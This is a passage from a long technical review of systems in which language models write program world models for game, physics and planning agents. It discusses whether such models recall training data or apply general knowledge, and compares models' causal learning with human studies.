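| WorldCoder's program, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

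The Pong scores are point differences in a game to 21, so PoE-World lost by about 12 points, and deep reinforcement learning overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means picking up the first key, early in a long game. The perfect averages there overstate PoE-World's reliability, because the researchers ran the planner three times on each learned model and counted those runs as part of training. On single attempts, PoE-World reached the key five times out of nine, and four times out of nine in the altered room.

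The comparison with WorldCoder shows how a language model's prior can do harm. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly and included a gun the game does not have, presumably because players can shoot in many other games. PoE-World's program had over 4,000 lines and depended less on the model's first guess being right. PoE-World prompts the model for several explanations of each change. If a player touching both a ladder and an unknown object starts to climb, the model writes one expert in which the ladder causes the climbing and another in which the unknown object does. PoE-World then uses later recordings to set their weights.

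A world model can also help an agent even when most of its predictions are wrong. PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of random test frames in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Adding constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of a conveyor belt, raised the planner's successes from two in nine to five in nine, although accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

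### One life, and a coffee shop

In a richer world, most of the small programs are irrelevant at any moment. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each program a precondition and an effect, like the operators in TheoryCoder, so that only programs whose precondition holds affect a prediction. The system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies. It receives no goals or rewards.

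The researchers tested whether each world model could pick out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The false ones broke a rule, for example by letting the player make a pickaxe without the materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time. With PoE-World's method of weighting the programs, the figure was 10.8%, and random guessing got 8.5%. WorldCoder never ranked it first. OneLife's model also ranked the better of two plans higher in each of three scenarios, such as making a sword before fighting instead of fighting at once. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the model is good enough to plan with.

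PoE-World and OneLife both assume that, given the past, chance affects each feature of the next state separately. This is a bad assumption for a business, where a day's customers and profit rise and fall together. *CASSANDRA* (2026) addresses the problem by taking causal structure from the language model as well as code. Code handles the predictable effects, such as paying for a new oven. A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, handles the random ones. The language model drafts several graphs from the simulator's documentation, and a search then alters them to increase this score:

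fit to the data − penalty for extra arrows + λ × log P(the model answers "yes")

The last term measures whether the graph agrees with the documentation. It is a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule, applied to a graph instead of a program, and λ sets its weight. Neural networks then learn from the data how strong each effect is.

In a simulated coffee shop, an agent planning with the full system finished 50 days with an average budget of 9,951. The agent averaged 1,670 when the search started from a random graph without the language model's help. An agent that treated the variables as independent averaged 4,853 and occasionally went bankrupt. All the versions predicted individual variables about equally well. This is some of the cleanest evidence in this field that a language model's knowledge is useful, because the researchers removed little else. But the documentation also contributed, and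 the simulator supplied the predictable effects in this test. The search also found that satisfied customers bring in more customers the same day, which the documentation didn't state, and it added a false link between coffee and milk stocks.

The system also did well in a harder theme-park simulation, where 95% of its runs avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% when it treated the variables as independent. But GPT-4.1-mini failed to work out one of the simulation's rules when it used WorldCoder's approach to writing programs. Each duplicate ride adds less excitement than the last, by a formula missing from the documentation.

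### Worlds with hidden parts

An agent that cannot see everything needs a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. In a textbook example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent should believe with 85% probability that it is there, and after hearing it there twice, with 97%.

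*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes POMDP Coder, a system in which a language model writes four short programs to model a world with hidden parts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of such a world. The programs describe where things start, how they change, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. The system starts with ten human demonstrations, and after every episode it learns the states that were hidden during that episode. A program passes the system's check if it gives each recorded outcome some probability above zero. As the researchers acknowledge, this favours vague programs, since one that allows an apple to be anywhere never fails.

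POMDP Coder matched or beat every alternative on the tiger problem, a rock-sampling problem and five modified Minigrid tasks. One alternative, a language model choosing its own moves, often got stuck in loops. On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, the system learned from demonstrations that an apple was always on a certain type of furniture. It then searched more efficiently than a robot that assumed the apple could be anywhere.

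Two restricted versions of POMDP Coder failed in ways more relevant to prior knowledge. One had only its own experience, in which random play never used the key, and its program lacked the rule that keys open doors. The other had only the demonstrations, in which nobody died. Its program lacked the rule that lava kills, and the agent walked into the lava. The language model could almost certainly have supplied both rules from what it had learned about games. But POMDP Coder prompts it for programs that account for the data, and has nothing like WorldCoder's optimism constraint, which led GPT-4 to write the rule about keys before there was any evidence for it.

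The assumption that the hidden states can be learned afterwards is generous outside a simulator. Learning them was easy with the robot because only the apple's position varied. Pinductor, by Six and colleagues, drops the assumption and scores programs by how well they predict what the agent saw.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) drops full visibility in some of its tests on card and board games. A language model gets the rules in English, recordings of random play and a fixed set of functions to fill in, and a planner uses the resulting program. With an "open deck", the recordings show everyone's cards, but with a "closed deck" they show only what the agent could see, so there is no complete next state to check the program against. The model therefore writes a second program that guesses the whole history of the game, including the hidden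 deal. When the game program replays the guessed history, it has to reproduce what the agent saw.

Suppose the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the agent holds the queen. A guess that the opponent also holds the queen fails the check. Guesses of the jack and the king both pass, even if the opponent has just bet heavily, because the check tests only whether a guess is possible, not how probable it is.

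The planner using the model-written programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten two-player games, and five of the ten had hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the games, so the model could not have known their code. But the prompt contained the rules, as it did for GIF-MCTS, so these results are weak evidence of prior knowledge.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but reports that a program can be accurate on recordings of random play and still not be good enough to win with. A good player steers toward situations that random players rarely reach, and the program may be wrong about those situations.

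*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in text environments, where an agent may read that a drawer is closed but not what it contains. The method learns programs from logs of text and actions alone, with no hidden states revealed. When the agent used the simpler version of these programs to look one step ahead, it succeeded on 76.4% of tasks, averaged over seven environments. This was at least as good as having a language model predict each outcome. Adding a memory for exact wording helped the programs reproduce the text, but the agent made worse decisions.

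### Laws from the model, numbers from the data

In continuous physics, a language model may know the form of a law without knowing the numbers in it. For example, it cannot know the length of a particular robot arm, but a few recordings of the arm moving are enough to measure it. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, divided the work on this basis:

1. In a single request, the language model writes six programs that embody different physical laws, each with up to 12 named constants.
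2. An optimiser fits the constants of each program to the recordings.
3. The system keeps the program with the smallest error when predicting five steps ahead on recordings it has not used for fitting.

One of their four tasks was to move the fingertip of a two-link arm to a target. The best program from the language model Qwen3.5 contained this law, where a and b are the two joint angles and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the links:

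fingertip x = base x + L₁ cos(a) + L₂ cos(a + b)

The model's initial guess for both lengths was 1.0. Fitting brought them within 3% of the true value, 0.12 metres. Bai and Xiong also ran their own versions of six earlier methods, including WorldCoder, PoE-World and POMDP Coder, in which the language model writes the numbers along with the law. None of the resulting programs used a trigonometric function. They treated the fingertip as a freely moving point, an error that fitting constants cannot correct.

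The system can also use a bank of 24 mechanisms, which the language model writes before seeing any environment. They are laws from twelve standard topics in mechanics and robotics, such as friction, springs and collisions. The bank then goes into the prompt with the recordings. A further stage, which Bai and Xiong call structural revision, adds code that the model has written and debugged for contact between objects, and measures the objects' shapes from the recordings. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks.

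| Language model | Best earlier method | Six programs, fitted constants | With the bank | With the bank and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.3% | 50.4% | 67.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.6% | 58.9% | 66.4% | 81.5% |

A program that predicts no change scores 22.7%, and planning with the real simulator scores 96.2%. The earlier methods ran without some of their original parts, such as exploring the environment, so the gap may be smaller in the settings they were designed for.

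The bank helped most where a model had not proposed the right law without it. On the arm task, Qwen3-Coder never proposed rotating links and succeeded 16.4% of the time, no better than with the program that predicts no change. With the bank, it succeeded 84.4% of the time. Qwen3-Coder had written the bank, so it could already produce the law, but the recordings had not prompted it to. The bank could help even without an entry on the matching topic. When the researchers removed the topic of jointed arms, Qwen3-Coder still succeeded 84.8% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 86.0% to 44.0%.

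The bank did not help with pushing a T-shaped block, which requires an accurate model of contact. Qwen3.5's first contact code turned the block about the wrong point. Getting the code right took nine physics tests on made-up scenes, and the last two targeted bugs that remained after the first seven. Across three runs with Qwen3.5, structural revision raised success on this task from 12.8% to 92.3%. Bai and Xiong wrote no physics code, but some of their own knowledge of physics went into the tests.

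In a task with two rooms and a dividing wall, the language models surprisingly failed to supply the core knowledge that walls are solid. Of 48 candidate programs from the three models, 43 let the agent walk straight through the wall, and the other five did not model the wall either. Only 21 of 892 recorded steps touched the wall, and the programs followed the recordings even though the models can describe walls as solid. The agents still succeeded about 94% of the time, so the error did little harm in this task.

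The VisualPatchWorld experiments give the best evidence here that a language model and a data-fitting method are good at different things. But the tasks involve trigonometry and friction laws, which people learn in a mechanics course. A child can reach for a cup without knowing either, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about whether the model's expectations resemble a person's.

### Programs for other people

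The game programs of Lehrach and colleagues encode which moves the other players are allowed to make, but not which ones they are likely to choose. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) addresses this with ROTE, a program synthesis system. From observations of someone's actions, a language model writes several programs that might produce them, such as "patrol the edge of the room". ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. Since people are not perfectly consistent, each program allows for a small chance ε of a different action. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. One mistake lowers a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to one that predicted the step correctly.

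The researchers wrote ten behaviours for a grid world with coloured blocks, and ten people acted them out. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of these recordings and predicted the next five. ROTE used a fairly small language model, with 16 billion parameters. It predicted people's next actions about as well as the human observers did, and better than the same kind of model did when asked for the next action directly. It also kept some of its accuracy when the same scripted character moved to a new room.

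ROTE was better than people at mechanical patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at patrolling clockwise and at tasks with a purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Infants seem to expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, so human prior knowledge ought to matter most on tasks with a purpose, yet the model supplied the least of it there. A stronger model might close the gap. The prompts may also be partly responsible, because they ask for short, efficient scripts that step through fixed states.

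### What the designers still provide

All of these systems get a good deal of help before they start:

| System | How it learns what objects or variables there are | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | A tool that reads the game's memory, which the researchers repaired by hand for each game | A demonstration and a ready-made test for whether two objects touch |
| OneLife | The researchers' rewrite of the game, which exposes its complete state | Broad expectations about survival games, such as hostile creatures |
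| CASSANDRA | Named variables from the simulator | Documentation and a list of which variables are random |
| POMDP Coder | Descriptions of the state, actions and observations, written by people | Ten demonstrations and the hidden states after each episode |
| Code World Models | The rules and a fixed set of functions to fill in | Recordings of random play |
| VisualPatchWorld | The simulator, or image-processing tools set up for each task | Expert recordings and physics tests |
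| ROTE | Coordinates, or a written description of the rooms and their contents | An instruction to look for simple scripts |

PatchWorld receives only text and must infer which facts to track, but the text already names the drawers and the apples. In Dong and colleagues' Mind-Studio, the file accompanying the recordings can include background on the game and a description of the goal.

As in the grid worlds, a ready-made list of objects supplies the prior that mattered most to Dubey and colleagues' players. It also greatly reduces the number of possible programs. An Atari screen has tens of thousands of pixels, while PoE-World's experts need only each object's type, position and velocity. Agents that must find the objects themselves face a harder problem.

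The list usually comes with informative names too, as it did for WorldCoder. Bai and Xiong's prompts instead used deliberately vague field names. On the arm task, the field "arm.x" looked like a position but held an angle. Qwen3.5 inferred this from the recordings and the word "arm", while gpt-oss-120b treated the angles as positions and wrote the wrong law.

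## Does the model apply general knowledge or recall the game?

The descriptions and object lists that designers supply are visible in the prompt, but help from the training data is harder to see. Most of these experiments use environments that anyone can download. Minigrid has been public since 2018, along with the code that defines what its keys, doors and lava do, and language models train on vast amounts of public code. A model that writes the correct rule for a Minigrid door may therefore be reproducing code from its training data. Researchers call it contamination when a test or its answers were in the training data. Tang and colleagues acknowledged this problem with Sokoban. Six and colleagues raise the same concern about Minigrid but do not establish that their model had trained on its code.

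Contamination casts doubt on the claim of generality but not the claim of usefulness, because it doesn't make an agent any slower on Minigrid. There is also a large middle ground between recalling a game and applying general knowledge. A model that has never seen Minigrid's code may still know from hundreds of other games that a red key opens a red door. That knowledge carries over to other grid games but not to tasks in a house.

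### Four ways to tell them apart

| Test | What to expect from recall | What to expect from general knowledge | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace names with empty labels | Performance falls if the names were what identified the game | Performance also falls, because words carry much of the knowledge | The model may recognise the game from its structure |
| Change a rule | The model keeps writing the old rule | The model tries the usual rule, then repairs it | The new rule may be familiar from another game |
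| Withhold the description | Little changes once the model recognises the game | Performance falls, most of all where the layout is hard to guess | The description may contain facts that nobody could guess |
| Compare the program with the true rules, case by case | It matches the published code, arbitrary details included | Sensible rules are right and arbitrary details are often wrong | A simple rule can match by coincidence |

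Removing names is the weakest test of whether a model is recalling a game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models' play barely changed when tic-tac-toe was presented without its name and with B and W in place of X and O. Summaries of their reasoning often named the game, which the models could recognize from its rules. A drop in performance would not settle the question either, as Dubey and colleagues' players showed.

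Changing a rule puts memory and evidence in conflict. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a problem that redefined the order of operations so that addition came before multiplication, making 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20. The model used the standard order anyway. An agent that writes programs can catch this kind of mistake by running its program on recorded steps, but only if those steps include a case in which the old and new rules give different results.

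Researchers can also avoid the problem by using unpublished games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* used one game for which a check had confirmed that the model could not recall the moves. The paper also points to gg-bench, which generates new games for this purpose.

Auditing the program is the most informative test, and it is possible only with agents that write programs. Good predictions can't replace the audit, because Bai and Xiong found that a single program, repaired until it fits, often predicts each next step correctly while containing the wrong kind of law.

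### How Pinductor learns

Six and colleagues applied most of these tests to Pinductor, their agent from May 2026 for worlds that it can only partly see. In its Minigrid tasks the agent sees a three-by-three patch in front of it and never learns its own position. It works like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, ten recordings of play and a code template. It writes four functions, for how things start, how they change, what the agent sees and what earns a reward.
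2. The program draws ten guesses at the hidden starting state. Pinductor applies the recorded actions to each guess and compares the view that the program predicts with the view in the recording.
3. Guesses that predict the view well gain weight, and Pinductor draws the next ten guesses in proportion to these weights.
4. A program scores well if its guesses keep explaining what the agent saw.
5. The model then receives the program, its score, its worst predictions and the cases on which earlier drafts disagree, and writes a new version.
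6. A planner plays using one of the best-scoring programs. After each of three episodes, the new recording joins the data and the model revises the program again.

In Minigrid the weight of a guess is, in simplified form,

weight ∝ (share of visible squares predicted correctly)¹⁵ × e^(−5m)

where m counts mistakes about the direction the agent faces and the object it carries. The view has eight squares besides the agent's own. A guess that gets one of them wrong keeps about 13% of the weight of a perfect guess, and one that gets the direction wrong keeps less than 1%. Unlike WorldCoder, Pinductor doesn't reject a program for a single error but only marks it down.

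The language model was Qwen 3.6 Plus. Six and colleagues chose recordings that included failures, to show the model what happens when things go wrong. A typical Minigrid run made 14 requests to the model and cost 22 cents. The table shows how often the agent won. "One proposal" means the agent played with the model's first program, without refinement or online learning. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a neural world model, had the same recordings and 1,000 episodes of practice.

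| Task | One proposal | Pinductor | DreamerV3 | True rules, same planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 30% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Corners (the goal is in a random corner) | 14% | 83% | 97% | 93% |
| Lava (a lava wall with one gap) | 8% | 83% | 39% | 90% |
| Unlock (a key and a locked door) | 11% | 53% | 87% | 100% |
| Four Rooms | 5% | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Block (stacking blocks) | 49% | 60% | 75% | 97% |
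| Minesweeper, easy | 14% | 67% | 20% | 60% |

DreamerV3 won more often than Pinductor on four of the seven tasks, but it needed far more practice. Without the recordings, it won nothing on Lava, Unlock or Four Rooms. The paper's figure of 330 times greater sample efficiency is based on 1,000 online episodes versus three, and it leaves out the ten recordings. If the recordings count as experience, the ratio is about 77.

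POMDP Coder, which learns the hidden states after each episode, did about as well as Pinductor on Minigrid. On Block, it won every time, and learning the hidden states helped a great deal. On the two harder versions of Minesweeper, the planner won at most 3% of games even with the true rules, so the poor results there were due to the planner.

When the same language model chose the moves itself from what the agent could see, it won 10% of the time on Lava and never on Unlock, so whatever it remembered of Minigrid was not enough to play well.

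### One proposal against the full method

Six and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as evidence against recall, because a model that was recalling the game should win with its first program. On Lava, the agent won 8% of its games with one proposal and 83% after refinement and practice. On Four Rooms, it went from 5% to 80%. The paper describes the prior as a source of proposals, which are accepted or rejected based on data.

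The comparison supports that, but much of the improvement could come from having more guesses and using the data to pick a good one. Suppose that 8% of first proposals for Lava always win and the rest never do. The chance that at least one of 14 independent proposals wins is then 1 − 0.92¹⁴, or 69%. The same calculation gives 51% for Four Rooms. The assumption is crude, but it suggests that for much of the improvement, the model need not learn any rule from the recordings that it couldn't have written before seeing them.

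First proposals also contain more knowledge than their win rates suggest. Six and colleagues call a program exact if its rules for state changes, reward and observation match the real ones in every possible case. When they sent the same request many times, between 34% and 40% of the programs for Four Rooms were exact. The planner wins 80% of the time with the true rules, so exact programs alone should have produced a win rate of at least 27%, but the observed rate was 5%. Six and colleagues blame the planner and the tracking of hidden states, but the 80% win rate was achieved with the same planner and tracking. Their check doesn't cover the function that sets the starting state, so errors there may be one cause of the gap.

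For Block, the paper reports three counts of exact first proposals: 18 of 50 when the request was identical each time, 14 of 25 when the random seed varied, and 44 of 50 in a separate audit. The audit count is inconsistent with the other results. Exact programs won 95% of their games and inexact ones won none, so 44 exact programs in 50 would give a win rate of about 84%. Single proposals won 49%, which implies that about half were exact, close to the 14 of 25. So the model's first program for Block is exact between a third and a little over half of the time. After refinement on the recordings, eight runs in ten had an exact program.

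### A rule that the recordings never test

The game Block is the best evidence about what happens when the data gives no information. Six and colleagues wrote the game themselves, so the model cannot have seen its code, although stacking blocks is a standard problem in AI. A gripper moves along a row of three columns and rearranges six numbered blocks into a tower. The agent sees only the stack below the gripper and the block it is holding. The actions are labeled only with the numbers 0 to 3.

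If the gripper is at the left end of the row and the agent tries to move it left, nothing happens. None of the 780 steps in the 15 recordings for Block shows this, because they come from a perfect solver, which never bumps into the edge. A program in which the gripper wraps around from the first column to the last fits the recordings just as well. As with the rules for the locked door, only the prior can favor one rule over the other.

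In eight of ten runs, the refined program correctly had the edge block the gripper. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't evidence of learning, because blocking may simply be the model's default. The description given to the model may also have helped, since it included the facts that two actions move the gripper "between adjacent columns" and that an action sometimes does nothing. In the other two runs, the program had the gripper wrap around to the opposite side, a rule many video games use.

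The error affects one case in six, and agents with the wrong rule never won. Under the wrap-around rule, one move left appears to have the same effect as two moves right, so the planner chooses the move left, but the gripper stays where it is. These agents spent 38% of their actions on moves that changed nothing, compared with 6% for agents with the right rule.

Playing the game did not reliably correct the mistake, even though an agent that pushes against the edge sees that nothing happens. Eight runs had exact programs in the first online episode, five in the second and six in the third. The two runs that began with the wrong rule kept it throughout. In three others the model introduced the error while revising a correct program, and only one of these recovered. The soft scoring is probably part of the reason. A few steps at the edge change a program's score only slightly when the score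 also covers hundreds of other steps, and Pinductor picks its final program at random from those that score nearly as well as the best.

### Taking the words away

When Six and colleagues replaced the names of environments and objects with less informative labels, Pinductor's reward fell on every task, although the model's output still mentioned Minigrid in 48 of the 50 runs. If recognising the library were all that mattered, reward should have held up, so the names must have carried other information, perhaps what keys and lava are for. But a mention doesn't show that the model relied on what it recognised, which weakens this inference. The model may also have just copied the word, since several class names in the ordinary prompt contain "Minigrid" and some may have survived the relabelling. POMDP Coder, which also learns from the hidden states, mentioned Minigrid in 35 of 50 runs. It lost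 less reward from the change and did better with the new labels on some tasks.

Withholding the description reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. The table shows average rewards. The last column gives the results of a simple method that has access to the hidden states and counts what followed each action in 1,000 recordings.

| Task | Full description | No description | Counting, 1,000 recordings |
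|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Four Rooms | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Lava | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Unlock | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

With ten recordings and no description, Pinductor did about as well as counting did with 1,000. That is a benefit of prior knowledge, although the figures come from only three runs per task. The paper goes too far in describing this condition as "stripped of every semantic cue". The code template in its sample prompts names the kinds of object, including key, lava and locked door, and the experiment varied only the description.

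The zero on Lava does not show that the model lacked the relevant common sense. Even the full description never mentions that lava is deadly. It describes a column of lava with one gap, with the agent in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. An agent that sees nine squares at a time may well need to know this layout more than it needs to know about lava.

On Block, Six and colleagues also varied the rest of the prompt. When they replaced the description with a neutral sentence, only three programs in ten ran and one in ten was exact. Giving the code's classes generic names made no detectable difference. With the comments removed, no program was exact, but only because the reward function returned its answer in the wrong form. Seven in ten still had the right rules for how blocks move.

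In another test they showed the model only sequences of actions and views as bare numbers, with no names, description, rewards or endings, and asked what kind of world had produced them. In most runs on Unlock it identified the key, the closed and open door, and the action that opens the door. In one answer it wrote that "7 represents a key or carriable object". On Block it identified the stacks and the actions for picking up and putting down. It never identified lava as a hazard, which is understandable because nothing in the sequences showed that an episode had ended. It often mistook the agent's marker for scenery, probably because the marker never moves within the view. It did not recognise Minesweeper, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

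These answers show that a language model can infer a key from a pattern of changes in which something disappears when the agent acts on it and a barrier later opens. Anyone who has played such games would think of a key, but so would a model that remembered Minigrid, so this test separates general knowledge from recall less well than Block does.

### Nonsense names and misleading ones

If names only ever helped, every experiment that removed them would show a loss. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a case in which nonsense is better. Their benchmark from June 2026, HERO'S JOURNEY, is a set of text adventures in which a warrior must defeat a guardian. In half of the tasks a hidden rule links the guardian's class and role to the weapon that works, and in the other half to the steps the warrior must take. The model reads accounts of earlier journeys that contain enough evidence to recover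 the rule. Its score is the share of tasks it completes multiplied by its efficiency,

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeded. With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt gives 1 and success on the third gives 0.17.

Zheng and colleagues ran each task with ordinary names and with made-up syllables. GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with both. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.126 higher with the made-up names on the weapon tasks, and about the same on the others. This is because the rules are arbitrary by design. A large opponent may need a small weapon, for example, so what a model knows about fighting can only mislead it. The experiment therefore measures how much irrelevant knowledge interferes, but can't show whether useful knowledge helps.

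It also exposed a different kind of recall, in which the models were probably copying from the prompt. On one type of weapon task, they scored best when they had seen only part of the evidence, and their scores followed the curve expected of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the examples. Some models also succeeded fairly often without being able to state the rule, while those of the seven human players who missed the rule generally did badly. A program world model largely removes this ambiguity about whether a model has learned the rule, because the rule is written in the code.

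*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) examines how names affect models' answers on 35 games written in a formal logic language. Models received the complete rules and five moves in sequence and had to give the resulting state. The researchers then replaced the names in the rules with numbered placeholders such as "term1", random strings, or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". The table gives the share of final states that were exactly right.

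| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild, which is fair for the average overlap between the predicted and true facts but not for the exact states. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average overlap was 0.87 with the original names and between 0.82 and 0.90 without them. For the two open models, the loss was close to total. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Real words with the wrong meanings did the most harm to all four models, because a word like "forest", unlike a random string, brings expectations that the model has to suppress.

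A farming game accidentally tested the models' expectations because its author had left out two rules, so a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any others. Both Gemini models predicted the next states as though the missing rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked directly, but it still followed common sense when applying the rules. A strong prior would lead an agent that writes programs to make the same mistake, but the assumption would then be in the code, and a recording of a player losing a crop would contradict it.

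### Copied code or reconstructed rules?

The programs that Pinductor's language model wrote give the best evidence on whether it was recalling Minigrid's code. More than a third of its first proposals were exact on the tasks with only walls and a goal, compared with about one in ten at most on Lava and Unlock, where the rules for lava, keys and doors matter. All the Minigrid tasks use the same basic rules for moving, picking things up and opening doors, so a model that had memorised the code should do about as well on Lava and Unlock as in an empty room.

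The mistakes are also ones that a copy of the game would not contain. In the real game, stepping into lava ends the episode, but in the first program that Six and colleagues print, lava blocks the agent like a wall. Half of the runs still had that rule after refinement, and they scored nearly as well as the others (0.46 against 0.51), because a planner avoids the lava under either rule. Their printed program for Unlock lets the agent walk onto the key's square. Minigrid does not normally allow this, and WorldCoder failed when it tried.

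A player who knew what lava and keys are for but hadn't read the code would make these errors. Recall still plays some part, since the model keeps naming Minigrid, and a rough memory of the library would help it with the conventions it gets right. On this evidence, the language model proposes rules from its general knowledge of games, with some help from memory, and the recorded data determine which rules are kept. That selection depends on the quality of the recordings, which is why the edge of the row in Block caused so much trouble.

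Six and colleagues did not reverse any of Minigrid's familiar rules, for example by making a door open only for an agent with empty hands. Their results therefore do not show how much data it takes to overturn a rule the model strongly expects.

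## Do the model's expectations match people's?

A high score in a game rarely shows whether an agent had the same expectations as a person, because learners with very different priors can reach the same score.

Suppose a door opened when someone pulled two levers at once. The rule could be that only the left lever matters, only the right lever matters, either lever is enough, or both are needed. The table lists invented priors over these four rules for two learners. Each learner then pulls the left lever alone, and the door stays shut.

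| Rule | Learner A, before | Learner A, after | Learner B, before | Learner B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever only | 30% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Right lever only | 30% | 75% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Either lever | 30% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Both together | 10% | 25% | 70% | 87.5% |

From the same evidence, A would now guess that the right lever alone is enough, and B that both levers are needed. Once each has pulled the right lever alone, both know the answer, and nobody could tell them apart. So a comparison of people and models has to look at early learning, at what each tries first, what each concludes from a few observations, and what mistakes each makes.

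### Choosing a potion

In Molinaro and colleagues' experiment, 175 people played an alchemist's apprentice. On each of 144 turns, they chose one of six potions, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. At the end, they took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes they could work out from the others. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes. Five models played a text version, 50 times each.

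People got the recipe right on 40% of turns and scored 64% on the six potions in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to repeat a recipe that already worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained further on psychology experiments, did worse than people during the game. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, and it came closest to people in how often it repeated a potion.

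People and models also searched differently. Many people tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, starting with the first and second, then the first and third. That way they only had to remember their place in the sequence. They did this about 13 times each on average. No model showed a similar pattern, even when the researchers shortened the models' record of the game to approximate human memory.

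In another version, the researchers replaced "potions", "ingredients" and other key terms with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets". The conclusions stayed the same, so the differences do not come from what the models know about potions.

The study measures what learners want to find out more than what they expect to find. A model that keeps brewing the same potion may have the same expectations as people about the other five. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort. When it was asked to reason step by step, its performance dropped less on the test, but its choice of potions hardly changed. Still, the choice of goal matters for an agent that writes programs, because the agent corrects only the rules that its goals lead it to test.

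### One cause or two

Developmental psychologists have a standard version of the lever problem. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Alison Gopnik describes one such experiment in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. Children and adults both started out thinking that single blocks were more likely to work than combinations. The researchers showed them a machine that either worked with single blocks or needed combinations, and then an ambiguous pattern with new blocks. After seeing a machine that needed combinations, children put the right combinations on the detector and adults did not. The researchers found the same pattern with low-income families in Peru. Adults seem to hold the single-block rule more firmly than children do.

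*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a text version of the blicket task. The models reliably worked out rules in which any one blicket is enough, but struggled when the machine needed several together, even with equally good evidence. This held across model families, sizes and prompt styles. The models' answers resembled adults' rather than children's, and the researchers suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults. We would expect shared mistakes like this if the models' expectations are human-like.

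Adults do better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine and four objects, two of which ("nexioms") made it work. A third of the participants chose their own tests, a third watched someone else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. When the machine needed both nexioms, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who only proposed tests. Six models also chose their own tests. The table shows how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right.

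| Learner | Machine needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

The researchers conclude that even strong models generally fall short of the top human performers. But they define top performers as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When the machine needed both objects, GPT-5's successful runs took 10.4 tests on average, against 11.2 for successful adults. With 32 possible explanations, five tests that each halved the list would be enough, so neither GPT-5 nor the adults were close to ideal. GPT-5's advantage is somewhat uncertain because its 24 runs per rule covered only six arrangements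 of the objects.

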